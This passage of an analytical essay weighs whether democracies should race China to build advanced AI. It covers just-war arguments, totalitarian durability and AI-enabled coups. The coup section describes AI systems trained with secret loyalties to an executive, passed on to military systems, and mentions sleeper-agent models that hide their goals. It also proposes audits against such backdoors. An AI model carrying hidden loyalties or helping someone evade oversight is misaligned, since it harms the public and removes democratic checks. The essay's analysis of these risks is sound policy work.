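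This seems a good reply to a scientist who mainly wants to avoid personal guilt, but it is less convincing when the people put at risk object. The Kenyan farmer has a stronger complaint against an American government that endangers his life than against one that fails to protect him from China. But the American government has a special duty to protect its own citizens, and it would breach that duty if it let them fall under a foreign tyranny. The distinction between causing and allowing harm therefore counts most heavily against racing when racing endangers foreigners.

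### Is this a supreme emergency?

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Churchill, a state may break even the rule against deliberately killing civilians. The danger must be both imminent and exceptional. Ordinary military defeat or the loss of some territory isn't enough, but the massacre of much of a population could be. Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he thought the prospect of a Nazi victory justified the bombing until roughly the end of 1941, though it remained gravely immoral.

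Chinese control of advanced AI could be exceptional in Walzer's sense if it would be as brutal and permanent as proponents of racing fear, but the loss of American primacy alone would not be. Human extinction would plainly qualify, but racing makes it more likely.

It is much harder to argue that the danger is imminent. By the summer of 1940, Germany had conquered France and was preparing to invade Britain. To rule the world with superintelligence, China would have to try to build it, succeed before anyone else, gain a decisive advantage and then choose to use that advantage for conquest. Forecasts of when anyone could build superintelligence differ by decades.

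Proponents might do better with the looser test that Walzer applies to first strikes. It requires a "sufficient threat" rather than an imminent attack: an evident intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. If an intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into a permanent one, waiting until the danger was imminent might well mean waiting too long. China's spending on AI and chips might also count as preparation. But proponents have not shown that China has an evident intent to subjugate other countries with superintelligence. And Walzer's test concerns attacks on the state that poses the threat, so it doesn't justify endangering bystanders.

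Racing doesn't target civilians, so perhaps it doesn't need an emergency to justify it. Writers on war disagree about this. Alex Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, would let leaders in an emergency expose civilians to greater risk as a foreseen side effect, but not attack them deliberately. Michael Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war* (2014), would extend the idea of supreme emergency to killing that is foreseen but not intended. He argues that if Walzer's emergencies exist, any situation in which a state may justifiably wage war ought to be one. On Neu's view, a state would presumably need an emergency before it could knowingly impose a risk of mass death by racing. On Bellamy's, it would need one to impose more risk than usual, and several percentage points of extinction risk is far more than usual.

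### Working for an AI company

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic might cause this, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. In his view, the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the danger. He writes that the "only viable justifications" for trying to build it appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway.

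Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, because a leading company can share alarming evidence, set good safety practices and support regulation. He feels worse when he imagines today's AI industry without it, but notes that one must also imagine what its staff would do instead, which is Glover's point about the scientist's alternative work. Like Glover, he also worries about how his choice will influence others, because people may read it as an endorsement of the company.

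Carlsmith also doesn't think that his decision depends on whether Anthropic is good for the world. He accepts that a person who joins a harmful institution will tend to strengthen it, but thinks that particular people can do enough good inside one to outweigh this. He doesn't try to settle in detail whether joining would be permissible as well as beneficial, and relies on a "reasonably strong intuition" that some safety researchers he knows are right to work at AI companies.

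He also considers the objection that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and that each should follow the policy it would want all of them to follow. He replies that some competitors say they are pushing ahead regardless, so Anthropic's choice would not be linked to theirs in the way the objection requires.

One reader wrote that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and that Carlsmith had ignored the option of campaigning for an international treaty instead. This is too harsh about the job, because Carlsmith was hired to shape how a model behaves, which is more like joining George's laboratory to work on safety than to develop its weapons. But for the same reason, a good case for taking his job isn't a good case for the company's decision to build frontier models, and still less for a state's decision to race. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when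 Anthropic should drop out of the race even if nobody else does, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

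## Would authoritarian control of advanced AI be worse?

How bad it would be for China to build advanced AI first depends on what it would gain. "China wins" could mean that Chinese companies sell most of the world's AI, that China becomes the strongest military power, or that the CCP rules the whole world permanently.

If Chinese companies led the market, other countries would lose income and might come to depend on products with the Party's censorship built in. But their governments could still regulate those products, subsidize alternatives and try to catch up. Chinese military superiority would be much worse, especially for Taiwan, because China could threaten its neighbours with less fear of the consequences. Even so, most other governments would probably survive, and they might eventually catch up. Of these outcomes, only permanent world rule seems comparable to an AI catastrophe, because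 nobody could reverse it.

The argument for racing depends mostly on the possibility of permanent world rule. Suppose that, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as 1, Chinese market leadership would be a loss of 0.01, military superiority a loss of 0.1 and permanent world rule a loss of 0.8. If a Chinese victory has a 10% chance of leading to permanent rule, and the other two outcomes are equally likely, then T, the badness of the rival winning and keeping control of its AI, is about 0.13. If the chance of permanent rule is 30%, T is about 0.28, and permanent rule accounts for 0.24 of that. In the first comparison between racing and holding back, racing was justified only if T was above about 0.27. Someone who accepted all these invented numbers should therefore race if the chance of permanent rule is 30%, but not if it is 10%.

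Permanent rule would also be much harder to achieve than a lead in the market. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world, by conquest or by taking control of a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. No totalitarian state has come close. Whether a lead in AI would give China such dominance is a separate question, but if it did, AI might also make it last.

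### How totalitarian regimes have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examines why the worst regimes of the twentieth century didn't last longer. He distinguishes totalitarian regimes, which try to remake human nature and control nearly every part of life, from merely authoritarian ones. He cites estimates that the Soviet government killed about 20 million civilians, the Nazis 25 million and Maoist China 65 million.

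Caplan borrows George Orwell's list, from the novel *1984*, of ways a ruling group can lose power. Foreigners can conquer it, it can govern so badly that the masses revolt, it can allow a strong and discontented middle group to form, or it can lose confidence in itself.

Conquest ended Nazi Germany. Caplan thinks Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and would have stayed in power for life if he had pursued a less aggressive foreign policy. The Soviet Union and China changed decisively when new leaders took over. After Stalin died, Nikita Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and killed far fewer people. The colleagues who later removed him stopped public discussion of the Party's mistakes, but they didn't bring back mass murder. In 1985 they ran short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his moderate reforms. In China, Deng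 Xiaoping won a brief power struggle after Mao's death and began to move the country towards a market economy.

Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes were most stable when they performed worst. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan thinks totalitarianism ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to preserve it, rather than because it performed badly.

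They became unwilling largely because they could see how people lived elsewhere. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, and what they saw abroad destroyed their faith in their own system. A regime can avoid this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and falls behind, until its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves. Caplan concludes that totalitarianism would be far more stable if it covered the whole world, because people would have no better system to compare it with and it would have no rivals to fall behind.

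Caplan admits that he has very few cases, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it counts as one. The pattern also fits China today less well than it fits Mao's China. He describes China since Deng as authoritarian rather than totalitarian, and says authoritarian regimes have been quite durable. Many of them make their citizens reasonably prosperous, so contact with richer and freer countries demoralizes their officials only mildly. The CCP has already escaped much of the dilemma that undid the Soviet Union, and did so without advanced AI.

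### Which ways out AI could close

AI would make revolt harder. A secret police force has always needed people to read letters and listen to conversations, and AI could do this for an entire population cheaply. Automated police and soldiers wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd. Ferdinand Marcos lost power in the Philippines in 1986 after part of his army defected and huge crowds protected the rebels, but machines under his control wouldn't have defected.

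Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer, because revolt was never its main weakness. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. If he is right, cheap surveillance and robot soldiers would do more for ordinary dictatorships, which are more vulnerable to revolt, than for a regime as frightening as Stalin's.

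Rulers also depend on their subjects to work and pay taxes. By one account, Western elites extended the vote because they feared strikes and revolution. If AI did nearly all the work, a strike would have little effect. Caplan notes that governments also have to treat people well to keep them and their money in the country. Emigration would do much less harm to a government with an AI workforce. Rulers would therefore lose much less by repressing people, though none of this would make a regime permanent.

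Disloyal officials are harder to deal with than disloyal crowds. Caplan thinks the real threat to a totalitarian regime is the secret sceptic who rises through the party, as Gorbachev did. He suggests that brain scans or genetic tests might one day keep such people out. He wrote before modern language models, which might serve a similar purpose by searching everything an official has ever written for signs of doubt. A ruler might also need far fewer officials if AI could do their jobs.

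A ruler who never died would not need a successor. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition forever. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind to a computer, or trains an AI to imitate his personality closely, and then fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

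MacAskill also describes a less personal method, taken from "AGI and Lock-in", a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A dominant government writes down the rules it wants to preserve and trains an AI to understand and enforce them. It ensures that all military and police machines obey those rules, and it prevents anyone from building machines that don't. It stores copies of the AI in several places so no single accident or attack can destroy it. As the working copies learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the American constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

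The population's preferences could change too. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs, whose makers can choose their preferences, and thinks parents or governments might eventually choose the preferences of human children as well. A dictator could then rule people who sincerely approved of him, so he wouldn't have to spy on them.

A dictatorship can be conquered as long as it has strong rivals. One that ruled the world would have none, but MacAskill thinks a dictatorship might be safe from conquest even without ruling the world. If technology made defence much easier than attack, it could hold its own territory indefinitely while freer countries survived elsewhere. That would still be terrible for its citizens, but much less bad than the global dictatorship that is supposed to justify racing to build AI.

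A regime wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can keep power for ten years and uses that time to secure another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such steps would add up to more than 10,000 years. But even a regime that is very hard to overthrow could be unlikely to last forever, because it would have to survive every step. A 95% chance of surviving each step would give it about a 60% chance of surviving all ten, and an 80% chance at each step would give it only about an 11% chance.

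The scheme in "AGI and Lock-in" also requires an exceptionally reliable way to control AI. Besides not killing everyone, the AI must keep following the same rules through thousands of years of learning and repair, despite all attempts to tamper with it. Someone who thinks that developers barely understand how to control AI should be less confident that a dictator could use it in this way. The dictator might also give up power or reconsider his values. MacAskill accepts this, but thinks a dictator is less likely to reflect seriously because nobody can make him listen to opposing arguments.

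Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He wrote on Econlib (2008) that a world totalitarian order was probably more likely than most people think. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. But he assumed that any world government would emerge gradually and begin as a democracy, with at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian later. When Nick Bostrom suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others, Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep the breakthrough to themselves for long enough. MacAskill, writing 17 years later, thinks an intelligence explosion could turn even a small lead into a decisive one. Caplan's 5%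 is a poor guide to what would happen if China won an AI race, because he largely ruled out the possibility that one country could use AI to subjugate the others.

Overall, AI seems most likely to block the ways out of authoritarian rule that mattered least in the Soviet and Chinese cases. Cheap surveillance and obedient soldiers are fairly close to existing technology, but they mainly prevent revolt. To prevent another reformer like Khrushchev or Deng from coming to power, a regime would need life extension, artificial successors or control over what its officials believe, which are all more speculative. It would also need to eliminate the free countries that earlier reformers envied.

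### Whether a secure and wealthy Party would rule better

Even a permanent dictatorship might be tolerable to live under. The CCP persecutes Uyghurs and Tibetans and polices what everyone in China says, and people who expect it to govern the world badly usually cite this record. That is good reason to condemn the Party now. But the Party worries about losing power, and it might behave differently if it had no rivals and almost unlimited wealth.

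Optimists think dictators are repressive because they are afraid. If everyone knew the Party could not fall, protests and banned books would no longer threaten it. Small drones could incapacitate anyone who turned violent, so the police wouldn't need to look for disloyal opinions. Advice from AI might also prevent the worst mistakes. Officials misled Mao about harvests during the Great Leap Forward, which by Caplan's figures starved 30 million people. An AI would have less reason to lie than a frightened official. If AI also made goods extremely cheap, a ruler who cared even slightly about his subjects might give them comfortable lives.

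Caplan's account of totalitarianism makes it less likely that more secure rulers would be less repressive. He argues that totalitarian regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power, and that most of it was meant to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state. If so, making rulers more secure would remove only a small part of their reason for repression. Stalin and Mao were very secure when they were killing the most people.

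On the other hand, Caplan also thinks that the leaders of such movements gradually lose interest in remaking human nature and concentrate on keeping control. The CCP today seems much further along this path than it was under Mao. A party that mainly wants control might well relax once it was sure of keeping it, but AI could also revive the ambition to remake human nature by making it easier to achieve. The Party could use AI to teach and enforce its ideology far more thoroughly than human officials can. Caplan notes that drugs or genetic engineering might produce a docile population without extreme violence, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Anyone who values freedom for its own sake would regard that world as a disaster, though it might be acceptable to someone who cares only about how happy people feel.

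Deng Xiaoping is a difficult case for both sides. Optimists can say he allowed more freedom than his own interests required. Their critics reply that the Party had lost much of its legitimacy after the Cultural Revolution and needed economic growth to survive. Deng permitted the freedoms that helped the economy, but he approved the crackdown on the Tiananmen protesters in 1989. If the critics are right, a Party that had nothing to fear would lose one of its reasons to repress people, but also its main reason to give them freedom.

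If one person controlled the most powerful AI, who that person was might matter more than which country they led. MacAskill worries that people who become global dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. But ambitious and ruthless people also rise to the top of democracies and companies. The advantage of an American victory would shrink if a government with such AI stopped answering to its voters.

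Some people who expect life under a secure CCP to be fairly pleasant still want the United States to lead, because they think open societies are better at moral progress. Over the past few centuries, argument and protest have led people to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously. A world government that allowed no serious disagreement might keep today's moral mistakes forever. The problem is the Party's system of government, not Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and has become a liberal democracy. The United States also naturalizes hundreds of thousands of immigrants a year, while China grants citizenship to hardly any foreigners. This difference may matter if an AI serves the interests of whoever its makers count as their own people.

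This argument can make T very large, but only if a democratic victory would lead to a much better world. Suppose that an excellent future is worth 100, a comfortable future under the CCP is worth 30 and extinction is worth 0. If a democracy would achieve the excellent future, CCP rule loses 70% of what is at stake, so T is 0.7. But perhaps American leaders would also entrench their own mistakes, or let a few owners of AI keep most of the wealth. If a democratic victory would be worth only 35, T falls to about 0.14, even though the CCP's future is just as good as before. Proponents of racing sometimes compare a realistic Chinese victory with an idealized American one, which can make their case look much stronger than it is.

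Still, a world run by the CCP would probably be worse than one led by democracies, even if the Party became less cruel. Nobody knows what either side would do with such power, but a government that tolerates opposition gives people a better chance of correcting its mistakes. This matters most if the winner's decisions might last forever. If China merely led the market or had the strongest army, people elsewhere could still criticize it and try something different.

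### Hook, Russell and the chance of recovery

During the Cold War, the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook disagreed about whether people should risk annihilation to avoid living under tyranny. Russell, by then a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, reportedly thought that nuclear disarmament would probably lead to communist domination, but that this was preferable to the prospect of nuclear war. This account comes from a hostile article in Christianity Today, which cited a February 1958 report in *Time*. Hook, an American socialist who had become a fierce opponent of Soviet communism, argued against Russell.

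According to *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Hook thought Russian rule over the world would be so dreadful that it would be better for the human race to cease to exist. On the scale used here, that would put T above 1. Russell replied that nobody knows the future, and that as long as people survive, it may be immensely better than the past. He gave the example of the Mongol emperors Genghis Khan and Kublai Khan, who were only a generation apart, and considered the times of the first horrible and those of the second admirable. He admitted that Hook could have cited plenty of counterexamples. In the end he relied on the claim that any chance of a better world depends on hope, which he conceded was not a logical argument.

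Hook's position, at least a few years later, was less extreme than the one Russell attributed to him. In *Partisan Review*, Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to think that the West could choose only between nuclear war and surrender. He argued that the balance of terror already offered an alternative, and that it might last until both sides disarmed under proper controls. He warned that the West might surrender and still end up "both Red and Dead". He also asked why resisting communism should be wicked if resisting Hitler had been justified, and accused his opponents of exaggerating the dangers.

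Defenders of racing only have to justify accepting some risk of annihilation, which is much easier than justifying a preference for annihilation. They can do this without believing that life under the CCP would be worse than death.

Hook also answered Russell's hope that people would eventually recover from communist rule. Resistance movements under Hitler could look to countries that were still free or still fighting him. Hook argued that under a worldwide communist government there would be no such countries. A communist dictatorship also organizes its own false underground to find and destroy the real one. And if the government had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, it could threaten to destroy any community that didn't hand over its resistance fighters. Hook added that people would then give up the fighters by the same reasoning that had led them to disarm, because nobody could survive a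 refusal.

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 gives Russell some support, because it is good evidence that people can recover from a tyranny that has free neighbours. If Caplan is correct, the Soviet Union changed partly because its leaders could see that people in freer countries lived better. The collapse is much weaker evidence that people could recover from the worldwide government that Hook feared, which would have no free neighbours, or from one that used AI to choose its own successors.

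Extinction is certainly permanent, whereas even the most secure regime might end if the machines eventually failed or a ruler had a change of heart. Russell's argument therefore still gives some reason to prefer survival. How much that matters depends on what life would be like in the meantime. If people under the CCP had lives worth living, a regime that lasted forever would be a terrible loss, but still better than extinction. Caplan, thinking of the tortures in *1984*, suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If life were that bad, a small chance of recovery might not make survival preferable.

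## Would a democratic winner stay democratic?

People who want the United States to build advanced AI before China usually assume that America would still be a democracy afterwards. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the moral case for an American victory depends on liberal democracies being much less likely than their rivals to misuse a decisive advantage. But an American government that used AI to defeat a foreign rival could also use it at home.

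### Why rulers need other people

A constitution restrains a president only if enough people would refuse to help him break it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt. They think this is because soldiers in those countries are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

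Officials can also refuse to carry out a leader's orders. In 1973, when Richard Nixon wanted to fire the prosecutor who was investigating him, his attorney general and deputy attorney general both resigned rather than do it. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the resignations made it obvious what Nixon was doing.

The need for taxes restrains governments too. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil are often less accountable, because they depend less on taxpayers. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies might also become less accountable.

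### How AI could replace them

Davidson and colleagues argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They stress that this is far beyond the systems that existed when they wrote, in April 2025.

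A head of state could seize power with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Suppose that during a confrontation with a rival power, the army buys robots to replace its infantry. As commander-in-chief, the president insists that they obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. To prevent a coup, the robots would sometimes have to refuse an order that a general insists is legal, and many people would hesitate to trust a machine with that judgement. A president with excellent AI advisers might also find a legal loophole that the robots would accept but human officers would never take seriously.

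The chief executive of an AI company could use secret loyalties instead. Once AI systems have replaced the company's human researchers, he could order them to design a new generation that secretly serves him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually the army would buy weapons with the same loyalty built in. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Existing models deceive people crudely, though, and testers can easily catch them. Detection methods should also improve, but an outside auditor might have weaker AI than the company, or no access to its training data.

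Someone with exclusive access to the most capable AI might not need the government or the army to adopt it. He could use it to hack into military systems, to design and manufacture weapons in secret, or to win elections and outmanoeuvre opponents until nobody could check him. He wouldn't have to defeat the whole army. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, because other forces didn't intervene. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, within four months of AI fully automating AI research, better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A company or agency a few months ahead of everyone else could then have far more capable AI than anyone trying to restrain it.

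These scenarios show what might be possible, but Davidson and colleagues don't say how many leaders would attempt a coup. The secret army seems the least plausible, because someone would have to build factories without being noticed. Openly loyal systems seem the most plausible, because a president already has a formal claim to that kind of obedience and would only have to press for it.

A coup in the country with the best AI would also be a disaster for everyone else. If that country can dominate all other states, as the case for racing assumes, then whoever seized power there could dominate them too.

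### What racing adds

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would concentrate power inside the country that won it. They reason that if an AI system could overpower foreign armies, the few people who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. Liberal democracy would then depend on those few people's goodwill and competence.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is fairly convincing for the kind of AI that Aschenbrenner expects, which could replace soldiers, police and officials. A president could use such AI to arrest a senator or to run a ministry after its staff resign. The United States developed the atomic bomb in secret, and its presidents have had the authority to launch nuclear missiles for decades without any of them becoming a dictator. This history doesn't refute the argument, because missiles can't arrest people or run ministries. The argument is much weaker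 for AI that merely gives a country better missile defences.

Racing makes this worse partly by encouraging secrecy. A government that fears theft will let fewer people see what its most capable systems can do, and people who don't know this can't object to how the government uses them. Companies also keep secrets, and when Davidson and colleagues wrote, no rule required American developers to publicly disclose what their internal models could do.

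A government might also merge the leading laboratories into a single project to pool their chips and improve security. The armed forces would then depend on one supplier, and no competing laboratory would have the expertise to check its work. The project might stay ahead of China for many years, as proponents of racing want, but it would also have a long lead over every other American institution.

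A race can also feel like an emergency. Davidson and colleagues expect rapid advances in military technology to put armies under intense pressure to adopt AI before testing it properly. They warn that officials who think their country's survival is at stake might regard badly vetted weapons as "a lesser evil". Wars, pandemics and political unrest could also prompt a president to install AI throughout the government under emergency powers, with little scrutiny from the legislature.

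Katzke and Futerman add that somebody would have to decide which orders an AI should refuse, and on what constitutional principles. This would take legal and political work as well as engineering, and they doubt that a hurried, secret project would leave time for it. They conclude that American democracy would be unlikely to survive even an American victory. That seems too strong, since Congress could impose some conditions at the start and the project's own staff might insist on others. But their argument shows that an American project could succeed technically and still destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

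Proponents of racing also face a conflict between security and accountability. Aschenbrenner wants much tighter security against Chinese theft, whereas Davidson and colleagues want several independent groups to have access to the most capable systems. They would also avoid centralizing development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Giving more groups access gives spies more opportunities. A democracy can try to vet outsiders carefully, but it probably can't maximize protection against both theft and coups.

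### The condition of American democracy

The United States would enter this period with weaker checks on its president than it had a few years ago. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, uses ratings by experts on each country to score countries from 0 to 1 on an index that combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and limits on executive power. The American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. In 2025 alone, the country dropped from 20th to 51st place out of 179 and lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Nord and colleagues call the 2025 decline the largest one-year fall in American history, in data that go back to 1789.

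Congress accounts for much of the decline. The score for legislative limits on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for judicial limits fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, and Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. The administration dismissed inspectors general, who investigate misconduct, at 17 or more agencies. Nord and colleagues also report that it removed senior people who were not personally loyal to Trump from the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the FBI. These removals had nothing to do with AI, but a president who wants loyal officials would presumably also want AI systems loyal to him.

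Trump has also expressed confidence in a president's ability to restrain himself. He said the only limits on his power were "his own morality". In September 2026, he said that a smart president is all the country needs to rein in AI, according to a *New York Times* article that Rendall and colleagues cite.

Other observers have reached similar conclusions. The Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky describes the American system as some type of authoritarianism, and the Century Foundation, a think tank, argues that American democracy "is already collapsing". The Steady State, a group of more than 300 former national security and intelligence professionals, believes the country is moving into competitive authoritarianism, in which elections continue but the government tilts them in its favour.

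These verdicts all rest on judgement, and people who study democracy may share political views that affect their ratings. V-Dem's figure for 2025 also includes no new assessment of elections, because its experts reassess their quality only in years when the country votes. They judged the 2024 elections free and fair. The November 2026 midterms will give them new evidence, and there are already some worrying signs. The Justice Department has asked nearly every state for voter registration lists and election records, and sued the 24 that refused.

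### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues think precautions could make the risk of an AI-enabled coup very low if work on them starts early enough. They ask developers to train AI systems to follow the law, and to make the systems that do AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties. Independent teams would test whether the systems obey these rules. Auditors would look for hidden loyalties in the models, the training data and the code. Security would have to guard against each developer's own senior executives as well as foreign spies.

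Governments should require these measures by law and in their contracts. The legislature should have its own technical experts so that it doesn't have to rely on the executive's account. The army should buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Government AI should not serve partisan interests.

Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined president could remove many of these protections on his way to seizing power. But they argue that he couldn't remove all of them alone, and that some leaders will consider a coup only if they see an easy opportunity. They also hope that powerful people will agree to strong rules now, while nobody knows who would benefit from weak ones.

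On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*). Outside auditors might catch an executive inserting secret loyalties into an AI system, if they had enough access and knew what to look for, but an overseer appointed by the president is a much less promising safeguard against the president.

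### Better odds than one-party rule

A proponent of racing can accept most of this and still prefer an American victory. American institutions are under strain, but they still obstruct the president in ways the CCP would not permit. Courts have blocked many provisions of Trump's executive order on elections. Four federal judges ruled that his orders against law firms that had represented his opponents were unconstitutional. States run elections, and many have refused to hand over their voter records. Newspapers report all this, even while the president sues some of them. In October 2025, about 7 million people protested against him at 2,700 rallies. China's democracy scores from V-Dem, by contrast, are among the lowest in the world.

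Democracies can also recover. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed roughly 70% of the episodes of democratic decline in the current worldwide wave, often by voting the government out after its first term. In Poland, for example, the opposition won the 2023 election and began to restore press freedom and undo the previous government's capture of the state. Chinese citizens have no comparable way to remove the CCP.

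Autocracies also face the danger of a coup. A Chinese leader could use AI loyal to him to free himself from the rest of the Party, just as an American president could use it to free himself from Congress. Several of the safeguards work only where some institution is independent enough to say no. For example, a legislature with its own experts can restrain a president, but it would be little use in a country where it takes orders from the ruling party.

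This is a good reason to expect better of an American victory, but past democratic recoveries happened under governments that still needed human soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A president who could rely on AI instead might not have to leave office after losing an election. Recovery is also slow and sometimes temporary. Poland was still less democratic in 2025 than it had been in 2015. Zambia elected a new government in 2021 and regained its status as a democracy, but lost it again in 2025. If AI advances as quickly as proponents of racing expect, the next election might come too late for a recovery.

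American elections also give foreigners little protection. Voters tend to punish a government that mistreats them, but they may tolerate one that mistreats people abroad. An American government that stayed fully democratic at home could still dominate countries whose citizens can't vote in its elections.

### What follows if the difference is one of odds

In the illustrative comparison between racing and holding back, a democratic victory without a catastrophe counted as no loss. On that assumption, racing was justified if T, the badness of rival control, was above about 0.27. If a democratic winner instead has some chance of turning into a regime just as bad as the rival's, and the other invented numbers stay the same, the threshold for T changes as follows.

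| Chance of turning, if the democracy holds back | Chance of turning, if it races | Racing is justified if T is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.27 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 48% | no value is high enough |

A fairly high risk of American tyranny makes little difference to the case for racing if racing doesn't affect that risk. A democracy with a 50% chance of becoming as bad as the CCP is still a better winner than the CCP. The threshold for justifying a race rises steeply only when racing itself makes the democracy more likely to become tyrannical. If racing raises that chance from 10% to 48%, the added risk of tyranny at home cancels out the reduced risk of tyranny from abroad, and the only net effect of racing is to make an AI catastrophe more likely.

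V-Dem's findings alone are therefore not a strong argument against racing. They matter more when combined with Katzke and Futerman's argument, because secrecy and emergency powers are more dangerous in a country whose legislature has stopped supervising the president.

The table is also based on the assumption that an American tyranny would be no worse than Chinese rule, which may be too favorable to the democracy. The CCP is a large organization whose leaders still depend on one another. Davidson and colleagues point out that someone who took power with loyal AI could replace even his closest allies. He could then govern entirely as he pleased. If that would be worse than rule by the Party, racing is harder to justify than these figures indicate.

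If the two sides differ only in how likely their victory is to lead to tyranny, a democracy can improve its own odds as well as keep its rival behind. In the example, racing lowers the chance of rival control by 26 percentage points. For a democracy that is already racing, safeguards that cut its chance of turning tyrannical after winning from 30% to 10% would lower the overall chance of tyranny by about 13 points, half as much as racing lowers the chance of rival control. The safeguards wouldn't make a catastrophe more likely unless they made the democracy lose its lead.

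## Is China racing, and would getting there first let it dominate?

The moral case for racing assumes that China is trying to build advanced AI first, that it can, and that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else. If China isn't trying or isn't able to, a democracy that races accepts extra danger for very little benefit. If being first brings only a temporary advantage, a Chinese victory would be bad, but it wouldn't lead to the permanent world rule that makes racing look like the lesser evil.

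### What China is trying to do

A government can want to lead in AI without wanting to build AGI, or want to build AGI eventually without trying to be first. Proponents of racing therefore need evidence that China is trying to build AGI first.

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, looked for evidence of a Chinese race to AGI in the country's public rhetoric, its investment, and whether it is concentrating resources as it would for a crash programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report his finding that none of this supports the view that China is currently racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he says that it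 is American companies that are racing to build AGI.

He returned to the subject in April 2026 with three co-authors, in "When the Chips Are Down". One of the co-authors set out much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. China's economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because steam power helped Britain rule much of the world, though this took decades. The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would need to do.

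Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute for AGI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Zhu's institute is a sign that some people in China want AGI, but not all of them are pursuing it the way American companies are.

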